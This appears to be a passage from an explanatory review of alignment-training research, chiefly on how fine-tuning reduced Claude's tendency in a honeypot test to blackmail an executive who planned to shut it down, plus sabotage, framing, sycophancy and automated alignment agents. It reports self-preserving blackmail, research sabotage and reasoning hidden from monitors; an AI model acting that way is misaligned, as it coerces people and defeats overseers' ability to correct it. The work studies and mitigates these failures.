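Anthropic had the opposite goal of removing a habit from Claude. In a 2025 test, Claude worked as an agent in a fictional company and read emails showing that an executive planned to shut Claude down and was having an affair. Claude sometimes threatened to expose him. Researchers call such a test a honeypot because it tempts the model to misbehave.

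*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training against this behaviour. Its tests covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, but not sycophancy. The study is still useful here because it shows how far a change in disposition can spread beyond the training examples. The table gives average misbehaviour rates for Claude Sonnet 4.

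| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first attempt used about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude had a similar opportunity to misbehave but did not. Although these transcripts closely matched the test, using them removed only a third of the misbehaviour.

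Next, the team added instructions to the system prompt while Claude was writing the training replies. The most effective version told it to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception, and to argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. Claude then discussed its values more often instead of just ignoring the temptation. The team removed the instructions before fine-tuning, so the model learned to reason that way without being prompted.

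The advice examples were very different from the test. In each, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude explains what it would recommend. Claude uses no tools, does not act on its own and is not the one under threat. The examples still worked as well as the largest honeypot dataset, with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens.

This result depended on how the replies were rewritten, not only on the subject of the advice. After Claude drafted each reply, the team had it compare the conversation with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, and rewrite the reply to fit. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, only slightly below the starting rate of 22%. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the user's question, raised the rate only to 2%, an increase that could be due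 to chance.

This contrasts with Sadasivan's failed attempt to train humility into small models. Claude could presumably already reason about ethics, so the training only had to make it do so more often. Model size is an obvious difference between the two cases, though it may not be the only one.

### Behaviour outside the honeypots

A low score on honeypots is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model was trained on honeypots, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit of many other situations. Honeypot training did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, even with 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behaviour.

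Released models showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those it was trained on, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Released models differ in many ways, so this comparison only weakly supports the experimental results.

Training on cases like the test also made the test less informative, because a low blackmail rate was now only weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. The same could happen with sycophancy. If a developer trained a model on benchmark questions where the user objects to a right answer, the model would give in less often on those questions but might still praise weak essays.

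The advice and honeypot replies differed in how they were produced as well as in the situations they covered. Claude rewrote the advice replies to follow its constitution, while the honeypot replies came from added instructions and a filter. That rewriting accounted for nearly all of the improvement on the honeypot tests, so it might also explain some of the better audit result. Rewriting the honeypot replies the same way would show how much the choice of situation matters.

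### Documents and stories about good behaviour

The team also tried to change how the model expects an AI to behave. They suspected that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. As some evidence for this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved often under its own name.

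To change these expectations, Kutasov and colleagues started from the base model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant. They trained it on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and stories in which AIs behave well, and then on ordinary conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories did not mention blackmail, and many described situations no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user.

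In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories describe a character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions, and many show it setting boundaries or handling self-criticism. Kutasov and colleagues are not sure these details matter, since any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

The 19% is not directly comparable with the 1% from advice training, because the experiments used different starting points and different tests. The 19% result still supports the suggestion in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that developers should start before preference training. To check whether later training would undo the gain, Anthropic took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on the constitution, and gave them all reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour. The versions that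 did better before this training still did better after it.

More varied reinforcement learning also helped. The team added tool descriptions, which the model never needed, and more complicated system prompts to ordinary chat exercises about harmful requests. The model's behaviour on honeypot tests then improved slightly faster, even though the users' requests were unchanged.

### Why good results can be exceptions

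Seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging summary of Anthropic's experience. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the finding that advice training stopped blackmail, despite the apparent conflict.

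*Teaching Claude Why* reports failures as well as successes. Honeypot training did not carry over to the audit, and the advice examples barely worked until Claude rewrote the replies. The team tried many datasets and kept improving the ones that lowered the honeypot scores, so it chose the final examples partly by their effect on the test, even though they looked nothing like it. A developer who writes one dataset for a new trait should expect a result closer to the team's average attempt than to its best.

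Training that transfers to one distant situation may not transfer to another. Even after training on the constitution, the models answered differently when the team asked what Claude believes than when it asked "what do you think". The team takes this as a sign that the models had not fully adopted Claude's character. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their tests cover a limited set of failures and that they don't fully understand why the documents work.

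These results don't establish how well training against sycophancy would generalise. They do suggest that the training examples should explain why honest criticism serves the user, as well as demonstrate it, and that the trained model should be tested in conversations very unlike those examples.

It may also become harder to check whether a disposition has gone. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the trained model's written explanations helped to show what had changed, because they gave ethical reasons for rejecting blackmail. If more of the reasoning stays inside the network, such explanations will be a weaker check. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore putting more effort into monitoring models' activations.

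### Leaving the search to AI agents

Finding a dataset that generalises took Anthropic's researchers many attempts, and AI agents can now do some of that work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to correct safety failures with little human help. The agent lowered failure rates on sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak, and did better than non-adaptive methods.

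Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, went further by assigning each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, one failure to reduce, such as deception or sycophancy. The agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and used the benchmark results to improve its next attempt. It also had to preserve most of the target model's general ability.

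Their main measure is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{headroom closed} = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{perfect}} - s_{\text{before}}}$$

If a model scores 60 out of 100 before training and 80 afterwards, the method has closed half of the gap to 100. Measuring the share of the gap closed makes it easier to compare failures that start at different levels.

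Across ten failures, the best methods significantly reduced the behaviour they targeted. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not used, to audits with several turns of conversation, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The team also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to design methods for the same benchmarks, and the best automated methods beat theirs. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not help.

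These results are a reason to expect better fine-tuning methods soon, including for sycophancy. But the agents had a benchmark that defined success, which researchers working on real products often lack. Such a benchmark is fairly easy to build for caving on factual questions but much harder for sycophancy in personal advice, because an agent could improve the usual sycophancy scores just by making the model curt.
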